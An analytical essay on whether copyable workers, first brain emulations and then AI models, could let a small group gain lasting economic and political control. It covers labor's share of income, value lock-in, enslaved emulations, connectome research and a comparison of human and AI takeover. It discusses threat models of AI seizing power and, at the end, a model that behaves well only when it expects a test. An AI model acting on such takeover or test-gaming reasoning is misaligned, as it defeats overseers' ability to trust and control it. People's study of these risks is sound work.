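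A tax on natural resources would avoid this problem, since landowners can't move their land. But Trammell and Patel put the resource share of income at 5 percent or less, and such a tax couldn't take more than that for long. They expect the share to rise eventually, if factories and solar panels fill the planet, and land ownership would then matter a great deal.

### Does labor's share really vanish?

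Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot but says labor's share would fall to zero only under narrow conditions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must grow faster than labor forever. Capital can keep growing only if its return always exceeds what savers demand for waiting plus what they lose as machines wear out or become obsolete. Albrecht argues that fast progress makes this condition harder to meet, because next year's model ruins the value of this year's.

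Suppose the return before depreciation never falls below 25 percent a year, however much capital there is, and savers demand 4 percent. If equipment loses 10 percent of its value a year, savers keep accumulating capital. If it loses 30 percent, the figure Trammell and Patel cite for the graphics chips that run AI, they eventually stop, and labor keeps part of the income.

The objection that machines would be imperfect substitutes for human workers is weaker against emulation than against AI in general, because an emulated accountant would be as close to a perfect substitute for the human one as anything could be. Human accountants could still find work at a wage equal to the cost of running a copy, but their share of all income would shrink as the copies multiplied.

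Some customers may still insist on a living human. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a follow-up to the essay with Patel, grants that labor's share of income need not vanish just because "robots can do everything", since some goods are "human-intrinsic". These might include a live concert or a confession to a priest. If people spend a growing share of their money on such things as they get richer, labor could keep a substantial share of income. But rich customers would pay most of those wages, and they could take their business elsewhere.

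Albrecht also warns that taxing capital hurts workers as long as labor matters, because less investment means lower wages. That is true for workers whose jobs the emulations support, but not for workers the emulations replace, because their wages stay up longer if copies are scarce.

A small group could dominate even if labor still received some of the income. If capital gets 70 percent of income and the group owns half of the capital, the group receives 35 percent of all income.

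### Owners who are no longer useful

All of this assumes that the law continues to protect property. Once hired minds make the investment decisions, a rich human contributes as little to production as a poor one. His income then depends on other people, or other minds, continuing to respect his property rights.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson sees a contradiction between AI dominance and stable property law, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, which covers his reply to Trammell and Patel in *AI and the Human Condition*. He considers an AI doomsday more likely than a world in which a few people hoard the capital. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains more generally that people in these economic debates often leave key assumptions unstated, some of them absurd.

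*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes a similar case for a world with many AIs and emulations, no single ruler and something like property rights. Its writer recalls a video game about building factories on an alien planet, in which he tried hard not to harm the natives but was very tempted to clear them off an oil field. He also cites real cases, such as America's repeated seizures of native land and the European partition of Africa. He guesses, without much confidence, that most biological humans would die out within 10 to 80 years.

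The colonial cases are good evidence that strong groups often ignore the property of weak ones, but as Hanson pointed out, they are weaker evidence about people who share a legal system. Short people do not kill tall people and take their houses, for example, partly because they would not know which group would be next. He therefore wanted emulations to live, lend and trade through the same institutions as humans, and warned against treating them as property. On this view, an owner who enslaves his emulations weakens the protection of his own wealth.

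Caplan answered that emulations live so fast that even a small risk adds up. In his Econlib review, he supposed that each generation of emulations has a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity. Roughly a hundred generations pass in a calendar year, so the risk is about 40 percent a year. Hanson replied that he had never meant to offer that much reassurance. At Caplan's rate, the group in the invented example would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of keeping its property for 29 years. This calculation assumes that each generation decides independently, but a legal system that has survived fifty generations is probably more secure than a new one.

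If property is this insecure, rich owners have a strong reason to control the police and the army, or at least the minds that run them, because a government strong enough to protect their wealth from everyone else could also tax it. The peaceful version of the scenario may therefore be hard to sustain without something close to a seizure of power.

### When wealth becomes rule

Owning most of something does not always bring power. Trammell and Patel mention that two firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, which hardly affects anyone's income. Wealth becomes political domination when the owners can keep the rules they want and nobody else can change them. That depends less on whether they own 50 or 90 percent than on what other people can still withhold from them.

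Loyal copies weaken strikes and mutinies by replacing the people who might refuse to work or fight. A government that gets its revenue from a few owners of data centers also needs ordinary taxpayers much less. People's votes might give them power for longer, but copies could outnumber human voters. If every copy could vote and each cost $20,000 a year to run, ten million extra voters would cost $200 billion a year. At $1 a year each, a figure Hanson used in his debate with Hughes, they would cost $10 million. One commenter on *Superintelligence 18* proposed giving each family of copies the same number of votes however large it grew. Another replied that less efficient families would still have to defend their resources against hacking, propaganda and force.

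Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even when nobody needs human labor. They suggest that real power may come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them, and that new technology may spread destructive power widely. A commenter on their essay, who had co-written a paper on the gradual loss of human power, was unconvinced. The commenter argued that biological weapons are a poor threat against a state that runs on machines, because they mostly threaten humans, and that a population able to make such threats would give the state a reason to want fewer people. This objection is strong, because a right to vote is poorly protected if it depends on people's ability to start an epidemic.

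Whether rich owners count as a "small group" depends on what they agree about. Suppose a thousand people each own 0.05 percent of all wealth, so together they own half. They compete for customers, land and government contracts, and none of them can give orders to the rest. But they all want low taxes on capital, and they can push for that without conspiring. They could shut everyone else out of politics and still have no common plan for the world.

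Rivalry among the wealthy could help outsiders, because a losing faction looks for allies. In 1867 Britain's Conservatives, competing with the Liberals, gave the vote to many working men in the towns. But those men mattered to both parties partly because the country needed their work. In an emulation economy, a billionaire who wanted allies might prefer buying more copies of emulations to winning over outsiders.

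The number of owners could also fall. Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, almost all wealth eventually goes to people who take roughly the amount of risk that maximizes long-run growth. For a repeated even-money bet with a 60 percent chance of winning, that means staking 20 percent of one's wealth each time. Wealth then grows by about 2 percent per bet, compared with 0.9 percent for someone who stakes 5 percent, while anyone who stakes everything soon goes bankrupt. If one of the thousand owners started with a thousandth of the group's wealth and grew it three percentage points a year faster than the others, he would own half the total after 230 years, or much sooner if he bought out or merged with his rivals.

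## Which outcomes would be catastrophes

Premise 5 is that a small group with lasting control would use it in ways that amount to a catastrophe. But a person who came to own half the world's wealth might spend most of it on hospitals, so to test the premise we need to ask what such people might do and whether anyone could later undo it.

### Existential catastrophe and lock-in

An existential catastrophe wipes out humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people but was not an existential catastrophe, because the survivors rebuilt. A dictatorship that killed nobody could be an existential catastrophe if it never ended and kept life far worse than it might have been.

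Lock-in makes a bad state permanent. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as a state in which key aspects of a civilization's future are almost impossible to change. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, rejects this definition because it doesn't specify for whom change must be impossible. A ruler may be able to free his subjects but never want to. The paper instead calls a feature of the future locked in from the moment when far fewer outcomes remain likely than before.

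By that definition, lock-in can be good, as with a permanent end to slavery. The writers admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision from a view that a society has settled on after long thought. Premise 5 therefore requires an outcome that is both very bad and locked in.

### Extinction and dispossession

A ruler with emulated workers does not need anyone else's labor, and if he is an emulation himself, he does not need farmland or clean air either. He might kill everyone else as a precaution against revolt. He might also cover the fields with solar panels and data centers and let people starve.

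Dispossession could happen without anyone intending harm. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their work and thinking, because voting and consumer choice then count for less. Emulated workers would have the same effect, since households without wages would have little to spend and firms would stop catering to them.

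Dispossessed people would have little to bargain with, but they could recover their land and income if the owners relented or turned against one another. Nobody could reverse human extinction, though another civilization might eventually replace ours. The philosopher William MacAskill guesses in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that if most other mammals survived us, one of their species would more likely than not give rise to a new civilization. If all life on Earth died, he thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe.

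In the emulation scenario, copies of a few people would already form a successor civilization. If those copies were conscious, free and happy, some people would count them as humanity's continuation. On that view, the deaths of eight billion others would be an enormous crime but not an existential catastrophe. If the copies felt nothing or lived in misery, the outcome would be an existential catastrophe as well as a crime.

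### A ruler who cannot die

Death has always limited how long one person's values can govern a country. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had himself emulated in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. He argues that the regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference.

The evidence on how much death matters is mixed. *AGI and Lock-in* reports Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. It also cites an analysis by Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. These could both be right, since most dictators lose power before they die of old age, but old age matters a great deal to the few regimes that survive everything else.

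A backup therefore adds little security by itself. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because it lost a war. To rule for centuries, an emulated dictator would also need soldiers who never rebel and a world without strong foreign enemies. Premises 2 to 4 would give him both. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, a dominant institution could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving to settle space.

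The regime would not need to be perfectly secure at first, because it could use a few decades of stability to make itself more secure. Suppose it has a 2 percent chance of falling in each year of its first decade and halves the risk every ten years. The yearly risks then add up to no more than 0.4, however long the regime lasts, so the chance that it never falls is about e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. If the risk stayed at 2 percent a year, its chance of lasting a century would be only 13 percent.

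A ruler who never dies can still change his mind, so immortality alone does not make his values stable. The argument for lock-in in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* nevertheless rests on AIs or emulations that, "being immortal, have forever stable values". *AGI and Lock-in* grants that human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, so new experiences might shift them. It proposes waking fresh copies of the original mind for important decisions, briefing them in different ways, and letting them argue or vote. If each of eleven copies independently had a 10 percent chance of having drifted, a majority would have drifted only about three times in 10,000. But voting protects only against random drift. A discovery about the world that would change the ruler's mind would probably change every copy's mind too. To prevent that, a regime would have to forbid whole lines of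 thought.

Some rulers might refuse to be emulated. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines a man, Dave, whose brain survives the scan, so that there is both a biological Dave and a digital one. It seems natural to say that the biological one is Dave and the other is a copy. If so, it is hard to see why the digital one would be Dave merely because the scan had destroyed the brain. One answer is that a person survives as whoever continues him most closely, and the copy does so only if the original is gone. Chalmers leans toward thinking that people survive destructive scanning, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it. A cautious dictator might hesitate too, and put his money into medicine that slows aging instead. His subjects would have little reason to care which he chose, because a copy with his plans and his army would govern as he did.

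Lock-in would be firmest if the regime could design its subjects. MacAskill expects the population of a future dictatorship to support the ruler sincerely, because they will have been built to. Such a regime would not need to spy on them. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, argues that computers, unlike human kings, can reprogram their servants to want to obey, so only an outside attack could bring down a digital ruler. Designing loyal minds requires a far better understanding of minds than making the first emulations does. Early on, a ruler could only choose loyal people and copy them. A regime that depended on their staying loyal might fall within a few decades, unless it learned to edit minds first.

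### Enslaved emulations and whether they count

If an owner ran a million emulations at a thousand times human speed, the emulations would together live a billion subjective years every calendar year, about an eighth as many as all living humans. If they were conscious and enslaved, their suffering could soon exceed that of all human slaves in history combined.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging how people treat them by analogy with the animals they copy. An experiment that would be cruel to a mouse is also suspect when done to an emulated mouse, even though nobody knows whether the emulation feels pain. The analogy is closer for a human emulation, which remembers a childhood and can explain what it objects to.

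In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds around 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The engineers trick her into believing she has escaped. If she then does something they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They pair unwanted thoughts with stress or fear until she stops having them. One stage of this training lasts about ten million subjective years, or just under two calendar years.

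Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs Emma. It creates her merely for use, destroys copies of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her thoughts, exploits her work, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. They do not predict that a typical emulation would go through all of this. But Emma's makers treat her this way even though they sincerely hope to solve humanity's problems, and a selfish owner would have the same reasons to do so and fewer scruples.

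The company might reply that it can make up for the suffering with large amounts of pleasure. Bradley and Saad doubt that it would do so, since most people buy cheap meat rather than pay extra for meat from happier animals. They also argue that treating someone kindly does not erase a wrong, and that pleasure for the final Emma does nothing for the copies that the company deleted in the process of making her.

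A willing worker is a harder case. An owner who scans someone who already accepts deletion, as Shulman imagined, does not have to brainwash anyone. The copy remembers agreeing, and if the original knew what the work would be like, that agreement carries some weight, though less if the copy wants to stop and cannot. Bradley and Saad give little weight to consent that a company has produced by deception and editing, but this objection does not apply to someone who accepted deletion before the scan.

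All of this depends on whether an emulation has experiences. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious, so an emulation would feel nothing even if it cried out. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so a good enough emulation would feel what the original felt. Nobody can settle the question by measurement, because no instrument detects consciousness.

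Chalmers argues for functionalism by imagining surgeons who replace a person's neurons one at a time with devices that have the same inputs and outputs. The patient's behavior never changes. If consciousness vanished, it would either go out suddenly when one tiny part was replaced, which seems extremely unlikely, or fade gradually. If it faded, a patient who had lost most of his experience of color, for example, would still sincerely describe bright colors and would be badly wrong about what he was experiencing. Chalmers finds that implausible too, and concludes that consciousness would most likely stay throughout.

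The argument is good but not conclusive. It assumes that the devices copy everything relevant, which the first emulations may not. A biological theorist can also accept that the strange patient is possible, since what the patient says and believes about his colors comes from machinery that the surgeons preserved. Chalmers expects that seeing friends behave normally after partial replacement would convince most people. But the first emulations will probably come from dead brains cut into slices, so the public may meet them as a company's product, and the company will profit if people believe they feel nothing.

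Even if an owner is 80 percent sure that his emulated workers feel nothing, he is taking a one-in-five chance of running the largest slave system in history.

Governments have abolished slavery before, and legal rights could end the enslavement of emulations if anyone outside the small group had the power to grant those rights. Abolition could even allow some deleted emulations to run again, if their files survived, but it could not undo the suffering that emulations had already gone through.

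### Losing human values through selection

Human values could also disappear without any ruler wanting it. When the people copied most are those who work hardest for the least pay, traits that take time away from work become rarer. Shulman's selection pressures and Hanson's wage competition both tend to have this effect.

The change could be very fast. Suppose one emulation in a thousand has no interest in friendship, music or rest, and this lets their numbers grow 10 percent more than the others' each month. They would make up half the population after about six years and 99.9 percent after twelve. Humans with the same advantage in each 25-year generation would take about 1,800 years to reach half. People could also edit themselves. MacAskill imagines zealots who make themselves unable to doubt their religion, and others who give themselves an unshakeable horror of unpopular opinions because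 their neighbors expect it.

Values can change for the better, though someone from a thousand years ago might be appalled by ours. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances as older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If it does, an undying ruler prevents progress by keeping values fixed. Competition among copies lets values change freely, but the values that win are those that take the fewest resources to run, which nobody has chosen after reflection. This drift would be a catastrophe if it removed what makes a life worth living, such as affection, curiosity or consciousness.

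This outcome seems less likely under a dictatorship, since a singleton could, as Shulman argued, limit competition. Selection is a greater danger if many rich owners compete and none can afford to employ less productive minds. The outcome would also be hard to reverse, because even if the archives still contained the original scans, the decision to revive them would belong to minds that no longer cared about what had been lost.

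### A selfish human or an alien AI

Human rule might still be preferable to rule by an AI with goals that mean nothing to us. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, lists the problem among the world's most pressing but ranks takeover by power-seeking AI above it. That ranking does not show which would be worse if it happened. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note he describes as rough, Davidson (2025) leans toward thinking that human rule would be worse.

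Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, while developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest and can watch them constantly. In early 2025 he judged existing systems to be nicer than most people. He acknowledges that an average person would not seize the world. Those who would are likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy), and some are sadistic or want revenge. An AI that seized power would also be worse than average, since its training would have failed. But Davidson thinks the training would mainly have failed to make the AI obey and cooperate, and might still have given it decent goals.

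Much of this case is about an AI that keeps some human values, because Davidson doubts that AIs would care about anything truly alien. He concedes that training on automated tasks may reward productivity more than kindness. In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a LessWrong discussion of the note, one commenter replied that neural networks often learn goals different from those their trainers intended, and that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out. Another pointed out that the chatbots in tests of generosity have nothing to gain or lose. If an AI's goals are alien, its good behavior during training is poor evidence of how it will act once it controls the planet.

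The best argument for a human ruler is that his wants may be cheap. Suppose he values his own resources, x, and everyone else's, 1 − x, on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling is worth as much as the last. If he gives everyone else a weight w, he chooses x to maximize

ln x + w ln(1 − x)

The answer is x = 1/(1 + w). If w is about a hundredth, he keeps 99 percent and leaves 1 percent for everyone else. In an economy a thousand times the size of today's, that 1 percent would be ten times what the world now produces, so even a very selfish person could make everyone else rich.

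If w is exactly zero, he takes everything, because on a logarithmic scale more is always better. The formula also applies to AIs, so one that gave people a weight of one hundredth would be just as generous. The comparison therefore depends on whether a human winner or an AI is more likely to give other people a positive weight, and on how likely each is to give them a negative one.

### Three imagined rulers

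An indifferent ruler wants comfort, long life and perhaps a few grand projects, and other people are either useful to him or in the way. He resembles an AI with alien goals, except that he probably has some friends and likes some music, so a few people and part of human culture may survive. Everyone else faces dispossession or death. He would run emulations like any other equipment, without checking whether they suffer. An AI with alien goals might do the same if emulated people were the best workers available, but it might instead replace them with software that feels nothing.

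A ruler who wants to be admired has a reason to keep his subjects alive and well fed, and housing them would cost him almost nothing. One of the LessWrong commenters argued that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want concerns other people, whether it is love or having everyone cower in fear. The ruler's subjects might have to attend parades in his honor for a thousand years, but for most of them that would be far better than extinction, and he might eventually get bored and loosen his grip. However, his vanity would protect them only if he cared that the admiration came from them, and he might prefer better admirers. Another commenter expected AIs to be funnier, friendlier and more attractive company than humans, which would give an uncaring dictator a reason to replace his human companions. He could also replace them with emulated flatterers.

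A vindictive ruler is much worse than either. He wants his enemies, or a group he blames for the world's troubles, to suffer. In the same discussion, a commenter argued that Hitler held back partly because he needed other people's cooperation, and might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced everyone with whatever he preferred. With emulation, a ruler could do worse than kill his enemies. He could have them scanned and copied, restore them whenever they broke down, and run them at a thousand times human speed, so that they experienced a thousand years of punishment in each calendar year. Davidson notes that a secure ruler has fewer practical reasons to mistreat anyone, but this does not help when he wants to be cruel. An AI with alien goals would gain nothing from revenge, but it might still cause suffering in the course of its work. Tomasik leaves open whether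 a rogue AI would produce more suffering than other futures.

How human rule compares with extinction therefore depends heavily on the worst rulers. For example, suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best possible future 100, and that 98 out of 100 selfish rulers would allow a future worth 20 while the other two are vindictive. Human rule is then better than extinction on average unless a vindictive ruler's world is worse than −980, almost ten times as bad as the best future is good. If the alternative is instead an AI with some human values that leaves a world worth 10, the threshold is −480.

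Many people would say that no suffering could outweigh so much good, while others think the torture of a few million copies easily could. The share of vindictive rulers matters as much as that judgment. If the struggle for power raised that share from 2% to 5%, the break-even point against extinction would move from −980 to −380. We can learn little from history about the right share, because every ruler so far has needed other people.

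## How near brain emulation is, and what changes if AI comes first

A ruler can't make a million copies of his bodyguard until someone learns how to copy a human brain. As of October 2026, the largest brain that anyone has fully mapped is a fruit fly's, and no computer model faithfully reproduces even that. AI models already do a good deal of skilled work, and their owners run many copies of them. Premise 1 is that emulations, or workers equally easy to copy, arrive without an intelligence explosion. Those workers now look much more likely to be AI models than scanned people, which also affects premises 2 to 4.

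### What the 2008 roadmap expected

The estimates of computing power in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap vary widely because they depend on how much detail the model needs. The low estimate, 10¹⁸ operations per second, is enough if all that matters is how the neurons connect and when each one fires. Tracking the electrical behavior of each neuron's branches raises the requirement to 10²², and adding the cell's chemistry raises it to 10²⁵. Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated the falling price of computers to project that a million-dollar machine would reach these three levels in 2019, 2033 and 2044.

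The first date was too early. The American supercomputer Frontier passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, but it cost about $600 million. The largest AI data centers are now many times faster than Frontier, at least at the less precise arithmetic that AI uses. A big company could therefore probably afford the computing for the roadmap's simplest kind of human emulation, but nobody knows what software to run.

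The most thorough update of the roadmap is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). They find that the main hardware limits on emulating mammal brains are now memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, rather than raw processing power. Large clusters of graphics chips have already run simulations that approach the human brain in scale, though with much simplified biology. These simulations don't copy any particular person's brain, because nobody has a human wiring diagram.

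### Mapping a brain one neuron at a time

Mapping a brain in enough detail to see single connections destroys it. Researchers preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, photograph each slice under an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron from one slice to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

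On 3 September 2026 an international team published the connectome of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. The work took 44 person-years of human labor, or about half an hour per neuron, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At the same rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take about 23 million person-years, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

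Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first complete connectome, of a tiny roundworm, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. They credit faster microscopes and AI software that traces neurons automatically. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

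| Brain | Neurons | Connectome | Cost or labor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm | 302 | 1980s | about $16,500 per neuron |
| Female fruit fly | about 140,000 | 2024 | 33 person-years of proofreading |
| Male fruit fly, with nerve cord | 166,700 | 2026 | 44 person-years |
| Mouse | 70 million | none | $7 billion to $21 billion (2023 estimate) |
| Human | 86 billion | none | $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron |

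Mapping a human connectome for $1 billion would require cutting the cost per neuron from $100 to just over a cent, a factor of about 8,600. The cost per neuron fell by a factor of 165 between the roundworm and zebrafish connectomes. It may now fall much faster than it did over the last forty years, because better AI could take over the proofreading. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope, could also save money, and it can label the molecules in each cell.

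The current projects are much smaller. According to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, the fly team's next targets are young zebrafish and another small fish, *Danionella*. In October 2026, The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* profiled Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome. He wants to make the method available across biology. His $19 million is less than a tenth of what Wellcome thought the imaging alone would cost for one mouse.

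### From a wiring diagram to a working brain

A connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily each neuron fires (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Modelers have to measure these values some other way or guess them.

A widely used fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, shows how far guessing can go. In simplified form, each neuron i has a voltage Vᵢ that fades toward its resting level. Whenever neuron j fires, the voltage of neuron i changes by

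w × Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the number of connections from j to i, with a minus sign if j inhibits other neurons. When Vᵢ passes a threshold, neuron i fires and its voltage resets. Every neuron has the same threshold and fades at the same rate, and w is a single number for the whole brain, which the modelers found by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the activity spread to neurons that move the fly's mouthparts.

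This result is impressive for such a crude model, but the model works partly because flies are built so much alike. Mineault points out that wiring determines much of a fly's behavior, whereas learning determines more of what a mammal's cortex does. An engineer is worth copying for what she has learned, and an emulation with her wiring but the wrong connection strengths might have none of her skills.

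To find the missing values, researchers would like to record a living brain and then map the same brain. Recording has improved about a hundredfold since 2008, measured in neurons and samples per second, and researchers can now record around a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has captured every spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal, not even the roundworm. Recordings and connectomes from the same individual are very rare. The team expects mapping to stay ahead of recording, since mapping large brains is becoming feasible while recording every cell in them is not, so modelers will have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules.

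Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond and are involved in mood, attention and sleep. Nobody knows which of these details matter. An emulation of a person would also have to learn, but a scan of dead tissue shows the connections at only one moment, not the rules by which they change.

### The fly that Eon said it had uploaded

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, the head of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, wrote on X that "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon had used the 2024 female connectome and Shiu's simple neuron model to control a simulated fly body. Andregg claimed 91 percent behavioral accuracy. According to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), he also thought the fly was conscious in a limited way. The published evidence was a few posts and a blog article,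 which neuroscientists at Montreal and Harvard found insufficient.

Eon's own advisers objected too. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had told the company not to claim an upload "unless you had damn good evidence". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Robin Hanson, another Eon adviser, reposted the comment. Hanson has written about emulation for more than thirty years and has reason to want it to succeed.

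Researchers at the University of Washington responded by connecting a model of the roundworm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body and training a separate artificial network to translate the worm's nerve signals into leg movements. The fly body learned to walk. Bing Wen Brunton, who led the work, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the result showed such models should be interpreted with caution. A worm has no legs, so its brain can't contain instructions for walking on six of them. The trained network must have supplied the coordination, and the same could be true of Eon's fly. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that its fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

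The critique has weaknesses. Brunton's team suggested that a randomly wired network would have done just as well, but did not test one. Peer reviewers of *The digital sphinx* pointed out that worm undulation and fly walking are both rhythmic, so the network may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. Because Eon had published no paper or code, the team also had to guess what it was refuting. None of this supports Eon's claim, since the burden was on the company to show that its fly walked because of the connectome.

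The male connectome set off a second wave of demonstrations in September 2026, in which programmers used simulated fly brains to play video games. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* (2026) explains that in the *Doom* version, the programmer decided which neurons would stand for moving, turning and firing. Nothing in the fly's own wiring corresponds to firing a gun. Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded flies", and found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

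Zanichelli and colleagues, following the 2008 roadmap, distinguish a simulation, which only has to match what a system does, from an emulation, which has to do it for the same internal reasons. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style and opinions but will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. The distinction matters to anyone who wants an army of loyal copies. Staged tests could show that a copied bodyguard behaves like the original in a hundred situations, but an owner planning a coup needs to know what it will do in a situation that neither the copy nor the original has faced.

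### How long a human emulation might take

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful emulation of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies, bees and small fish, may be possible within the decade for at most a few hundred million dollars. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person about a million times as many. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation?* estimates that simulating a human brain is "likely a few decades" away. This estimate is not independent, since one of the institute's scientists helped write the 2025 report, and people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it. Zanichelli and colleagues counted fewer than 500 people in the world working directly on brain emulation in September 2025.

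According to the key findings, the bottleneck is experimental data rather than hardware or algorithms. The present situation therefore looks less like the runs of Sandberg's 2014 model in which everybody waited for faster computers than like the runs in which neuroscience came last. In those runs, the first emulation could arrive suddenly. Companies are also building huge data centers for AI that could be switched to running emulations as soon as the first one worked.

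AI might speed up the arrival of brain emulation by doing the proofreading, designing experiments and fitting the models. But AI good enough to turn a few decades of neuroscience into a few years would already be a copyable scientific workforce. Human emulations therefore seem unlikely to come before AI that can do most skilled office work. For that to happen, companies would have to stop improving AI for decades while brain research carried on, or AI would have to hit some limit that brains do not share.

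### Copying, speed and ownership when the worker is an AI

AI models do far more useful work than emulations, and no emulation of any animal has ever done a paid job. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on certain AI research problems that involve optimizing a program. The same models usually fail at complex debugging.

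The argument about copying applies almost unchanged to AI, since a trained model is also a file. The model's owner may start with more hardware than an owner of emulations would, because training a large model takes far more chips than running one copy. If a company trained a model on 100,000 chips and needed ten to run a copy, it could run 10,000 copies as soon as training ended.

AI also shares the speed advantage of emulations, since a model on fast chips already reads and writes much faster than a person. Like an emulation restored to a rested state, an AI model normally starts each job from the same saved file. It keeps nothing from the last job unless somebody gives it notes, and restarting it this way doesn't require any copy to accept its own deletion first.

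AI models' skills are less even than an emulation's would be. An emulation of a good general would have all of the general's abilities, including those nobody can name. AI models learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to remain slower in messier fields. The owner's advantage would therefore appear first in software, hacking and some kinds of science. Someone trying to seize a country with AI workers might have thousands of brilliant programmers but none able to persuade a nervous colonel to join.

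AI also isn't limited, as emulations were, to the level of the person scanned. Engineers don't fully understand a trained AI model either, but they write the program that trains it, and they can get a more capable model by changing that program and using more data and chips. An owner of AI workers can therefore expect better ones next year. This strengthens premise 3 and makes an intelligence explosion, which premise 1 rules out, harder to dismiss.

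Ownership of the leading AI models is already concentrated. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and few organizations can keep paying for that. But the companies that build the leading models mostly sell access to them, and some developers publish their model files for anyone to download. As Hanson argued about emulated engineers, a leader gains little over rivals who can hire the same workers. A company's advantage depends on how much better the models it keeps for itself are than those it sells, and on how long they stay better.

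If AI comes first, one of the four kinds of control disappears, because nobody can become the first AI in the way that an ambitious politician could become the first emulation. The other three remain. A company or a state could own the AI workers, someone could steal them, or they could act for themselves. The last possibility is more worrying than it was for emulations, because an escaped emulation would at least be a person, with wishes that other people could understand.

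The lead-time calculation for premise 4 is the same, with running AI models in place of emulations. Leads may be harder to keep, because AI researchers change employers and publish papers, and a rival who learns a training method does not need to steal the finished model. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that if AI progress began to accelerate by itself, companies with only slightly different technical skill could end up with very different capabilities and power.

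### Loyalty that comes from training

An owner of emulations can copy someone who has been loyal for thirty years, whereas AI models have no such history. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* stresses that modern AI designs differ fundamentally from brains despite the similar vocabulary. A model's character comes from training, in which developers repeatedly adjust it to make the answers they reward more likely.

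With a trained AI, the owner can aim for any combination of skill and obedience and correct it in the next version, instead of having to find somebody who is both brilliant and obedient and persuade her to have her brain sliced. But he is less certain of the result, because the model has no life history from which to judge its loyalty. Training rewards behavior that the trainers can see, so a model that behaves well only when it expects a test would get the same rewards as a loyal one.

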